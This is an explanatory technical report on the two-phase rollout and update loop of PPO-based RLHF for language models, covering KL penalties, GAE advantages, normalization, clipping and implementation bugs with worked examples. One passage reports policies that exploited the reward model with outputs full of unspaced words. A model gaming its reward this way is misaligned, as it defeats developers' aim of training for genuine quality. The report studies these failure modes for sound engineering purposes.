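# The two-phase rollout and update loop in PPO-based RLHF for language models

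## What PPO-based RLHF trains, and the loop it repeats

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of their output. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Much of the best-known work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

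PPO alternates between two phases. In the rollout phase, the language model writes a batch of responses while its weights stay fixed, and the training program scores and stores the responses. In the update phase, the program changes the weights in a series of small steps computed from the stored responses, then throws them away and starts again.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought this loop to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) scaled the loop up to 6.7-billion-parameter models that summarized Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to the open-ended requests of GPT-3 users, which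 produced the InstructGPT models.

### The language model as a policy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given the current state. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the current text with the chosen token added to the end.

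The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an example from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, GPT-2 continues the prompt "usually" with the three tokens ", he would". Their log-probabilities are −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87, or probabilities of roughly 3.6%, 0.7% and 2.1%, so the response has a probability of about five in a million. Training programs store log-probabilities because sums are easier to handle than products of tiny numbers.

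Rewards are much scarcer than actions. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as one time step, but their reward model scores only the finished summary. The InstructGPT paper describes its setup as a "bandit environment", the standard term for a problem with one action and one payoff. The model responds to a prompt, receives a single reward, and the episode ends. Both descriptions are in use, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats PPO as the typical token-level method. PPO has to divide one score among what may be hundreds of token choices, and it trains an extra model to help with that.

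### Four models in memory

The policy is one of four models that a PPO run normally keeps loaded. It usually starts as a language model already fine-tuned on human-written examples.

The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number. In the 2019 code, the network produces an output at every token, but the program uses only the last one.

The reference model is a copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It generates nothing. The program uses it to compute how probable each response would have been under the starting model, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy has moved away:

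$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the coefficient that sets the penalty's strength. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

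The value model, or critic, predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished response. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), it typically has the same architecture as the reward model, except that it outputs a prediction at every response token. Developers train it to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both initialized it with the reward model's weights.

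PPO-based RLHF usually uses four models, though the count depends on whether the value model, or critic, is a separate network. In the 2019 code, it was only an extra output layer, a "value head", on the policy network. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate weights because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the pretrained policy early in training. The models can also differ in size. The InstructGPT team used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic.

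### The policy gradient and its appetite for fresh samples

The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average score over the responses that the policy would write. Schulman and colleagues begin from the most common estimator of its gradient. Written out as an average over the $n$ tokens of a batch, it is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

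For each token $a_t$ in the batch, the program finds the direction to change the weights that would make the token more probable in its context $s_t$. It multiplies that direction by the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the value model expected, and averages the results over all tokens. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward that followed the token minus the value model's prediction. If the value model predicted 0.2 and the rest of the response received a total reward of 0.5, the advantage is +0.3 and the token becomes more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely.

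The estimator depends on who wrote the samples, and a short derivation shows where that dependence comes in. Treat the whole response as one action and its reward as given. The expected reward is then $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, a sum over all possible responses. Differentiating it gives $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, and since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, this equals

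$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ at the front makes the sum an average over the policy's own responses. There are too many possible responses to add up, but sampling from the policy weights them correctly, since a response with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred samples. The weighting is correct only if the samples come from the policy with its current weights. After one optimizer step the weights are different, but the stored batch still contains responses in their old proportions.

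A toy example, constructed for this report, illustrates the error using a policy with one adjustable number instead of billions. The policy chooses between tokens A and B, and the probability of A is the logistic function of that number. Token A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The critic predicts 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. When the two tokens are equally likely, a typical batch is half A and half B, and the estimator returns the correct gradient of 0.25. If repeated steps on this batch then raise the probability of A to 0.9, the correct gradient falls to 0.09 because little reward remains to be gained. The estimator still returns 0.25 on the old batch, and would do so however close the probability of A came to 1.

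Schulman and colleagues call repeated steps on this plain loss with the same batch "not well-justified" and report that in practice they often lead to "destructively large policy updates". The strict remedy would be to sample a new batch for every step. PPO instead weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips that ratio to make several steps on one batch tolerable.

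### The loop, line by line

The 2017 paper states the whole procedure as a short piece of pseudocode, Algorithm 1. Its lines translate into language-model terms as follows.

1. **Run the old policy.** In the original, $N$ parallel actors each follow the old policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ in an environment for $T$ time steps. In RLHF the program draws prompts from a dataset and the language model writes a response to each. An "actor" is then one of many responses in progress at the same time, and $T$ corresponds to the response's length in tokens.
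2. **Estimate advantages.** The reward model scores each finished response, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, and the value model makes a prediction at every token. From these numbers the program computes one advantage per token.
3. **Optimize for $K$ epochs on minibatches of size $M$.** The program goes through the stored tokens $K$ times in small portions and changes the policy's weights after each portion. It trains the value model in the same phase.
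4. **Replace the old policy.** The assignment $\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \theta$ makes the newly trained weights the ones that generate the next batch. The stored responses have served their purpose, and the loop returns to the first line.

RLHF doesn't match Algorithm 1 exactly, and the differences are in episode length and units. Algorithm 1 collects segments of fixed length, and in the style of implementation it follows, a segment is much shorter than an episode, so the value function has to estimate the rewards that come after the segment ends. In RLHF, a response to a prompt is normally a complete episode with its score at the end. The 2017 paper also measures $M$ in time steps, up to the full $NT$, whereas RLHF papers usually count responses. For example, the batch size of 512 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization means 512 prompt-response pairs.

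Critic-free variants of PPO, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), use the same loop but replace the value model with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt.

### Three meanings of "frozen"

Descriptions of PPO speak of frozen or fixed models in senses that are easy to confuse, because they refer to different stretches of time.

| Model | Its job | When its weights change |
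|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | Never during the run |
| Reference model | Anchors the penalty for drift | Never during the run |
| Old policy | Generates the batch; its stored log-probabilities are the denominator of the ratio | Once per turn of the loop |
| Value model | Predicts the reward to come | During the update phase only |
| Policy | The model in training | During the update phase only |

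The table has five rows for four models because the old policy does not need a separate copy in memory. It is identical to the policy during the rollout phase, and once the updates begin, the program needs only the old policy's log-probabilities it recorded for the tokens in the batch.

The old policy and the reference model are the two models most often confused. At the first optimizer step, both have the same weights as the policy. By the thousandth iteration, the old policy has gone through 999 rounds of training, while the reference model still has its original weights. The loop compares the policy with the old policy to limit how far it moves on one batch, and with the reference model to penalize drift over the entire run. Lambert warns about this confusion alongside his code example, where the old log-probabilities come from generation time and the reference model is used only for the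 penalty.

The reward model and the reference model usually stay fixed during the PPO run. In the online version of their experiments, however, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during PPO and retrained the reward model 19 times. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each outer round and also continues to train the reward model.

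### Batches, steps and epochs

A rollout is one response together with the quantities that the program records about it, and a rollout batch is everything collected in one rollout phase. The program splits that batch into minibatches. Each minibatch produces one optimizer step, a single change of the weights. One full pass over the stored batch is an update epoch (also "PPO epoch" or "inner epoch"), and one rollout phase followed by one update phase is an iteration. The number of steps per iteration is therefore

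$$\text{optimizer steps} = \frac{\text{batch size}}{\text{minibatch size}} \times \text{update epochs}.$$

Hugging Face illustrates this with a batch of eight rollouts, split into two minibatches of four and used for four update epochs, which makes eight optimizer steps. The program reshuffles the batch before every epoch, so rollouts 6, 4, 0 and 7 share a minibatch in the first epoch, while 6, 7, 3 and 2 share one in the second. Only to save memory, the program also splits each minibatch into two micro-batches of two. It runs the model on one micro-batch at a time, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once it has processed the whole minibatch. OpenAI's 2019 code lacked this feature and had to spread its batch over eight GPUs.

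For their full-scale summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues used two million rollouts in batches of 512, with four update epochs per batch and one minibatch per epoch. That comes to about 3,900 iterations and 15,600 optimizer steps.

"Epoch" can be ambiguous here, because elsewhere in machine learning it means a pass over the training dataset, which in RLHF is the set of prompts. *REBEL* (2024), which compares PPO with several other algorithms, lists "train epochs: 1" and "num epochs: 4" among its PPO settings. The first is presumably one pass over the prompts, and the second four update epochs per batch. The settings for REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, include only "train epochs", which fits that reading.

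The two kinds of epoch treated the data differently in the runs by Stiennon and colleagues. Each run of one million rollouts drew on roughly 273,000 Reddit posts, so each post came up between three and four times on average, and the policy wrote a new summary each time. Training used each summary for four update epochs and then discarded it.

Other terms also vary in meaning. In *DeepSeekMath*, an "iteration" is an outer round that begins with a new reference model, a "step" is one cycle of sampling and updating, and a "GRPO iteration" is one of the repeated updates on the same samples. A "step" in that paper corresponds to an iteration in this report and can contain several optimizer steps.

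## The rollout phase: generating, scoring and storing responses

The rollout phase takes a batch of prompts and produces the data the update phase needs, namely responses, their log-probabilities, and a reward and an advantage for every token.

### Prompts and responses

The program first draws prompts from a dataset. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction of the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues used 116,722 Reddit posts and a million rollouts. The program shuffled the posts, drew them without replacement and reshuffled when it ran out, so each post came up eight or nine times.

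Prompts differ in length, but the software processes a batch as a rectangular block of numbers, so it fills out short prompts with a padding token, a placeholder that carries no text. The Hugging Face code puts the padding on the left so that every prompt ends at the same position and the response can start right after it. When a post ran over 512 tokens, the program dropped its last paragraph instead of cutting the post off mid-sentence.

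The policy then generates the responses. At each position, it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program divides the logits by the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, converts the results into probabilities and draws one token. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and the 2024 reproduction used 0.7. OpenAI's 2019 code drew from the entire vocabulary, whereas many text generators exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. Excluding tokens changes the distribution that the samples come from, and PPO's calculations require that distribution.

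The rollout phase runs without computing gradients. During training, the software normally keeps every layer's intermediate results to calculate how each weight should change. The rollout phase changes no weights, so the program can discard those results and save memory. It stores the recorded probabilities as plain numbers, which stay the same when later optimizer steps change the policy.

### Scoring the finished text

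Once a response is complete, the reward model processes it together with its prompt and produces an output at each token. In Hugging Face's reward models, only the output at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the response, is a usable score, because Hugging Face trained the models to give a meaningful output there. For one summary, a 1-billion-parameter reward model produced −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 near the end, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so the summary's score is 0.65. The earlier outputs were almost always negative in every response the team examined, regardless of its quality.

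Three more forward passes (runs of the text through a network) supply the other quantities. The policy and the reference model each give a log-probability for every response token, and the value model makes a prediction at each position. These passes are much faster than generation because the complete text is already available, so each network can process all positions at once instead of token by token. The policy pass partly repeats work, since generation already produced those probabilities and a program can store them. The two sets should agree, apart from small differences between the generation and training software.

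### A reward for every token

The reward model gives one score per response, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model splits naturally into tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. PPO-based RLHF uses this to construct a reward for each token:

$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

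Here $T$ is the last token of the response and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy.

In a made-up example, a response has three tokens. The old policy gives them log-probabilities of −1.0, −0.5 and −2.0, and the reference model gives them −1.2, −0.5 and −1.5. The differences, old policy minus reference, are 0.2, 0 and −0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a score of 1.0 added at the last token, the rewards are −0.02, 0 and 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.05. They add up to 1.03, the same total as applying the penalty to the whole response.

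The third token earns a small bonus because the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the policy does. Individual gaps can have either sign, but their average over many samples from the policy estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The minus sign in front of $\beta$ is easy to omit. In the worked example in Hugging Face's 2023 post on the OpenAI code, the printed formula adds $\beta$ times the gap to the reward. A program that followed it literally would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

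Lambert explains that PPO subtracts the penalty from each token's reward before computing advantages, while GRPO normally puts a separate penalty term in the loss. PPO's penalty is therefore fixed once the rollout phase ends. The policy may move further from the reference model during the update steps, but the rewards won't reflect this until the next batch.

Published values of $\beta$ vary widely. The 2024 Hugging Face runs used 0.05. OpenAI's 2019 code started at 0.15 for its stylistic tasks and adjusted it during training to keep the measured divergence near 6. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions and settled on 0.02 with a reward model trained on human preferences and 0.002 with one trained on simulated preferences. They add that a suitable value depends on the scale of the reward scores and on when training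 stops, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

Researchers also disagree about how much the penalty matters. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model with PPO and a learned reward model. With a plain implementation, the reward kept rising, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve, and responses became longer and more uniform. Adding a per-token penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer, and the researchers call the penalty critical. They contrast this with earlier work at Anthropic, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect. The fifty-fold difference in the coefficient may explain much of the disagreement, though the two projects' reward scales may also have differed.

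A KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 doesn't guarantee good outputs either. Two of Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter summarization runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward. Their total reward was still higher than in the other runs, because PPO had found outputs that the reward model overrated by more than the penalty subtracted. The summaries contained long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

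### From rewards to advantages

Nearly all of the reward sits on the last token, and the value model's predictions help to spread the credit. Its prediction before token $t$ is $V(s_t)$, and its prediction after that token is $V(s_{t+1})$. The temporal-difference (TD) residual combines the token's own reward with the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would make later rewards count for less. RLHF normally uses $\gamma = 1$ because, as Lambert puts it, the unit of optimization is the whole completion. No reward remains after the last token, so the next value there is 0.

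Suppose the value model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 before the three tokens of the example. The first residual is −0.02 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.18. The second is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.30, and the third is 1.05 − 0.7 = 0.35.

With a perfect value model, each residual would be an unbiased estimate of that token's advantage. Real value models make errors, and a residual depends on two of their predictions. One can rely on them less by waiting longer before using a prediction. A two-step estimate adds up two actual rewards and uses the prediction that follows them, a three-step estimate adds up three, and so on:

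$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}.$$

Longer estimates depend less on the value model but take in more of the randomness of the tokens sampled later. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages estimates of every length. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed the method and used it to teach simulated robots to run and stand up. They give the $k$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Each $k$-step estimate is itself a discounted sum of $k$ residuals, so the weighted average simplifies to

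$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

The second form lets a program work backwards from the end of the response. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token's advantage is its residual, 0.35. The second token gets 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.63, and the first gets 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.6325, or about 0.78. The program also adds the advantage at each position to the value prediction there to get a return, which serves as a training target for the value model.

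| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, old policy | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Reward | −0.02 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Value prediction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| TD residual | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Advantage | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Return | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

The first token has the largest advantage because the value model predicted only 0.2 at that point and the rewards that followed summed to about 1. With $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage would be only its own residual, and the first token's would drop to 0.18. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the sum of all later rewards minus the value prediction, which gives 0.83, 0.65 and 0.35. Schulman and colleagues show that with $\lambda = 1$, errors in the value model don't bias the estimate but its variance is high, while with $\lambda = 0$ the variance is typically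 much lower but the estimate is biased whenever the value model is wrong.

The bias can be large in long responses. The value head in the 2019 code starts with all its weights at zero, so at first it predicts 0 everywhere. Every residual then equals the token's reward, and when $\lambda$ is 0.95, the weight of the final score shrinks by 5% for each token further back. The first token of a 24-token response would receive about 31% of the score, and the first token of a 53-token response about 7%. A good value model prevents this because its predictions rise early in a response that is going well. Dubois and colleagues avoided the issue by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

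A value model that starts from the reward model's weights already has some information about quality, but before the end of the text it outputs the mostly negative numbers described above, which nobody trained it to produce. Results differ on whether this starting point helps. In preliminary experiments, Dubois and colleagues reached much higher reward-model scores by starting the value model from the reward model rather than the supervised fine-tuned model. Zheng and colleagues found that both starting points led to similar final results. They found it more helpful to train the value model for a while before PPO, which gave better advantage estimates and steadier training. The choice of weights may matter mostly in the early iterations, before the value model has adapted.

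### Normalizing over the whole batch

Before using the advantages, most programs normalize them (also "whitening"). They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \frac{\hat{A}_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The size of a policy update then depends less on whether the reward model's scores range from −1 to 1 or from −10 to 10. The result still depends on which tokens are used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The 2019 code computed them separately for each minibatch.

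If the three tokens of the example made up a whole minibatch, normalization would turn 0.78, 0.63 and 0.35 into 1.08, 0.25 and −1.33. The update would then make the third token less likely, even though it turned out better than the value model predicted. Normalizing over a whole rollout batch can also flip signs, since any advantage below the average becomes negative. But an average over several hundred responses is fairly stable, unlike a minibatch average, which depends on which handful of responses the shuffle put together.

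The tokens in a response share one score, so their advantages tend to move together, and the number of responses is a better measure of independent information than the number of tokens. The mean of four independent responses typically misses the true mean by roughly half a standard deviation, compared with about 0.04 standard deviations for 512 responses. Reshuffling between update epochs could also give a token near the average a positive advantage in one epoch and a negative one in the next, although its response has not changed.

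Dividing by the minibatch's own standard deviation causes another problem. Some minibatches contain only responses that turned out about as the value model predicted, so there is little to learn from them. Normalization scales up their small, mostly random differences until they count as much as the large differences in other minibatches.

Dubois and colleagues report that normalizing per minibatch made training unstable when minibatches were small, so they normalized over all the rollouts of an iteration instead. Their final settings used 512 rollouts per iteration, split into two minibatches of 256, and two update epochs. They mention the instability in one sentence of an appendix, without measurements, so it's unclear from their account how small a minibatch has to be to cause problems. With minibatches of 256, the two methods should give nearly the same numbers. The numbers are identical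 when a batch has only one minibatch, as in the 2024 Hugging Face runs, so such settings would not have exposed the weakness of the original code.

There is weaker support for normalizing at all. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study, on simulated locomotion tasks, that found no significant improvement from it, and they recommend controlling the scale of the rewards instead. If a program does normalize, using the whole batch removes a source of noise with almost no extra computation, and the program can do it once, before the update phase begins. The 2019 code also rescaled the rewards in each minibatch, so it had to compute the advantages there too, during the update phase.

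### What the batch contains

At the end of the phase, the program holds the following data for each response. It has already used some of these items and keeps them only for monitoring.

| Stored item | Later use |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response tokens | Input for the policy and the value model at every optimizer step |
| Mask marking the real response tokens | Keeps prompts and padding out of the losses |
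| Log-probabilities under the old policy | Denominator of the probability ratio |
| Log-probabilities under the reference model | None in PPO once the rewards exist; useful for tracking drift |
| Reward model's score | None once the rewards exist; useful for tracking progress |
| Per-token rewards | None once the advantages and returns exist |
| Value predictions | Limit how far the value model may move, if the program clips its loss |
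| Advantages | Weight of each token in the policy's loss |
| Returns | Targets for the value model |

A program can also postpone some of these calculations. In Lambert's example code, the value model's loss function takes the per-token rewards and the old value predictions and computes the returns itself, as plain sums of later rewards without GAE. Either way, the rewards must already include the penalty, because the value model learns to predict returns with the penalty subtracted.

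### Errors in the stored log-probabilities

Mistakes in this phase rarely crash the program. Training continues on wrong values, and the first sign may be an odd reward curve hours later. Three of the faults that Hugging Face discusses in its reconstruction of the 2019 code affect the log-probabilities, and they also affect the reward because the KL penalty is calculated from those log-probabilities.

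One mistake is to sample at a temperature such as 0.7 but record log-probabilities from logits that haven't been divided by it. The recorded values then describe a different distribution from the one that produced the tokens. Suppose the policy gives two tokens, A and B, probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reference model gives them 90% and 10%. Over samples from that policy, the log-probability gap (policy minus reference) averages +0.044, so the policy receives a small penalty. At temperature 0.7, the program draws A about 88% of the time. With unscaled log-probabilities, the average gap becomes −0.019, and the policy receives a bonus for differing from the reference model. If the program divides both models' logits by 0.7, the average gap is about +0.054, which is a penalty again. In an informal test without the scaling, Hugging Face saw the KL divergence rise faster than expected and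 performance deteriorate.

Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass to help prevent overfitting, causes a different kind of error. Two passes over the same text with the same weights give different log-probabilities. This makes the penalty unreliable, and, as Hugging Face notes in the 2024 paper, the probability ratio is no longer 1 at the start of the updates. A random difference of 0.2 in a log-probability corresponds to a ratio of 1.22, outside the usual allowed interval of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO could treat the token as having moved too far before any training. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off for policy training, and both Hugging Face reproductions did the same.

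Padding can also shift the positions of tokens. A language model uses each token's position as part of its input, so the program has to number the real tokens as if the padding weren't there. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a prompt with one real token and two padding tokens is followed by a response of three tokens. OpenAI's code gives the four real tokens positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. Counting the padding would put the first response token at position 3 instead of 1, and the model would assign it a different probability. Hugging Face's generation function already corrects the positions, and generation collapsed when the team supplied corrected positions as well.

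Checking the probability ratios before the first optimizer step catches some of these errors. The old and current policies are identical at that point, so every token's ratio should be 1, up to rounding. The check catches dropout, but not a missing temperature division if the program omits it in both phases, because the numerator and denominator are then wrong by the same amount. It can miss wrong positions for the same reason. Detecting those two errors requires comparing the stored log-probabilities with the ones used during generation.

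### Errors in the reward

Other faults leave the log-probabilities intact but give a response the wrong score. One common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token for padding as well. Hugging Face warns against this because it affects the supervised fine-tuning that comes before PPO. Training ignores padding, so it would also ignore the end-of-text token, and the model would never learn to stop. Summaries from a model trained this way often ran on until they reached the length limit.

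The shortcut can also make the program take the score from the wrong place. The 2024 code finds the end of a response by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one position. If the padding and end-of-text tokens are different, this lands on the end-of-text token. If they are the same, the search stops at the end-of-text token, and stepping back lands on the last token before it. In the summary described earlier, the program would have recorded 0.24, the output at the question mark, instead of 0.65. Some padding differences do less harm. Hugging Face found that moving the padding from the right of the text to the left of the prompt changed the average score of its 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only about 0.0005.

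A response that reaches the length limit without finishing has no valid score, because the reward model learned to judge text only at the end-of-text token. OpenAI's 2019 code handled a similar problem in story continuation by using a period as a rough sign that a sentence had ended. It sampled exactly 24 tokens, continuing even past an end-of-text token, and cut the text at the first period from the 16th token on. If there was none, it replaced the reward model's score with −1. The 2024 summarization code samples a fixed 53 tokens, turns everything after the end-of-text token into padding and gives −1 to any response that never produced one. Hugging Face calls this the "EOS trick", after the end-of-sequence token, and says it gives every response a defined reward and teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

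The second effect depends on how finished responses score, because a fixed −1 discourages unfinished text only if finished text usually scores higher. Hugging Face shows several summaries of one Reddit post with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The summary from a 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4, the human-written one −1.7, and the one from the PPO-trained model 2.9. An unfinished response, at −1, would have ranked above both the supervised model's summary and the human one. This one post is weak evidence about typical scores, since Hugging Face shifted its reward models' scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. But the effect of the −1 still depends on the reward model's scale, so a team that uses a model with a different scale has to choose the number again.

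## The update phase: gradient steps on the stored batch

In the update phase, the program trains the policy and the value model on the batch it has just stored. For each optimizer step, it takes a minibatch, runs both models on it, computes a loss and adjusts their weights.

### Recomputing the log-probabilities

Each gradient step reuses the tokens, old log-probabilities, advantages and returns from the rollout phase unchanged. The policy's log-probabilities and the value model's predictions change whenever the weights do, and Lambert, in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, names them as the two quantities that the program has to recompute at every step.

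At the start of each update epoch, the program shuffles the batch and splits it into minibatches. The policy then processes the prompts and stored responses in one minibatch. This pass generates no new text and only computes the probability the current policy assigns to each token the old policy sampled. Unlike in the rollout phase, the software keeps the intermediate values it needs to compute gradients.

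The program compares the new log-probability of each token with the stored one to get the probability ratio:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \exp\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

The third token of the example response in the previous section had a stored log-probability of −2.0. Suppose earlier gradient steps have raised the token's current log-probability to −1.8. Its probability has then risen from 13.5% to 16.5%, and its ratio is $e^{0.2}$, or 1.221.

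The simplest objective multiplies each token's ratio by its advantage and averages the results. The gradient for one token is $\hat{A}_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. When the ratio is 1, this is the ordinary policy gradient. At later steps, the factor $\rho_t$ corrects for the change in the token's probability since the rollout phase. In the two-token example from the first section, the old batch still gave a gradient of 0.25 after the probability of A had reached 0.9, when the correct value was 0.09. The ratios at that point are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and weighting the same batch by them gives 0.09.

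The correction is exact in that case because the policy makes a single choice and the batch contains both tokens in the right proportions. A real batch usually contains only one continuation of any long context, and its advantage is noisy. If that advantage is positive, the product of ratio and advantage keeps growing as the token's probability rises toward 1. Schulman and colleagues therefore expected unconstrained maximization to change the policy far too much, so they added a clip.

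### The clipped objective

PPO maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. With the common choice $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so a token's log-probability can rise by about 0.18 or fall by about 0.22 before the ratio reaches a limit. Inside the interval, the two terms are equal and the clip has no effect. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

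| | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive advantage** | Gradient remains and raises the token's probability | Gradient is zero |
| **Negative advantage** | Gradient is zero | Gradient remains and lowers the token's probability |

A token's gradient becomes zero once its probability has risen far enough when its advantage is positive, or fallen far enough when its advantage is negative, but the gradient remains if the probability has moved in the wrong direction.

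The third token has a ratio of 1.221 and an advantage of +0.35. The unclipped term is 1.221 × 0.35 = 0.427, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.42. The minimum is the clipped term, which doesn't change with small changes in the weights, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage were −0.35, the terms would be −0.427 and −0.42. The minimum would be the unclipped term, which still depends on the weights, and its gradient would push the token's probability back down.

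Because all tokens share the same weights, a step that favours one token may also raise the probability, and so the ratio, of a token with a negative advantage. Without the minimum, that token would lose its gradient as soon as its ratio rose above the interval, and its probability could stay too high. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested PPO without the minimum on simulated robot tasks, and it failed on all of them.

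In the two-token example, the clip takes effect when the probability of A reaches 0.6. The ratio for A is then 1.2 and the ratio for B is 0.8, so both gradients become zero. Further steps on that batch change nothing, although A is still the better token. The policy has to generate a new batch before training can improve it further.

GRPO calculates the advantage differently from PPO, but *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO uses the same one-sided clipping rule. Findings about clipping in GRPO runs are therefore somewhat relevant to PPO, though the two algorithms differ in other ways that affect stability.

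### The value loss

The value model trains on the same minibatches. Its loss is the squared difference between its current prediction and the stored return, $(V_\theta(s_t) - \hat{G}_t)^2$. The return $\hat{G}_t$ was computed partly from the value model's earlier predictions, but the program treats it as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it.

OpenAI's standard implementation of PPO also clips the value loss, which the 2017 paper doesn't mention. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, write it as

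$$L^V = \max\Big[(V_\theta - \hat{G})^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - \hat{G}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from the rollout phase and $\epsilon$ has the same value as in the policy's clip. The maximum plays the role that the minimum plays in the policy objective, since this is an error to reduce.

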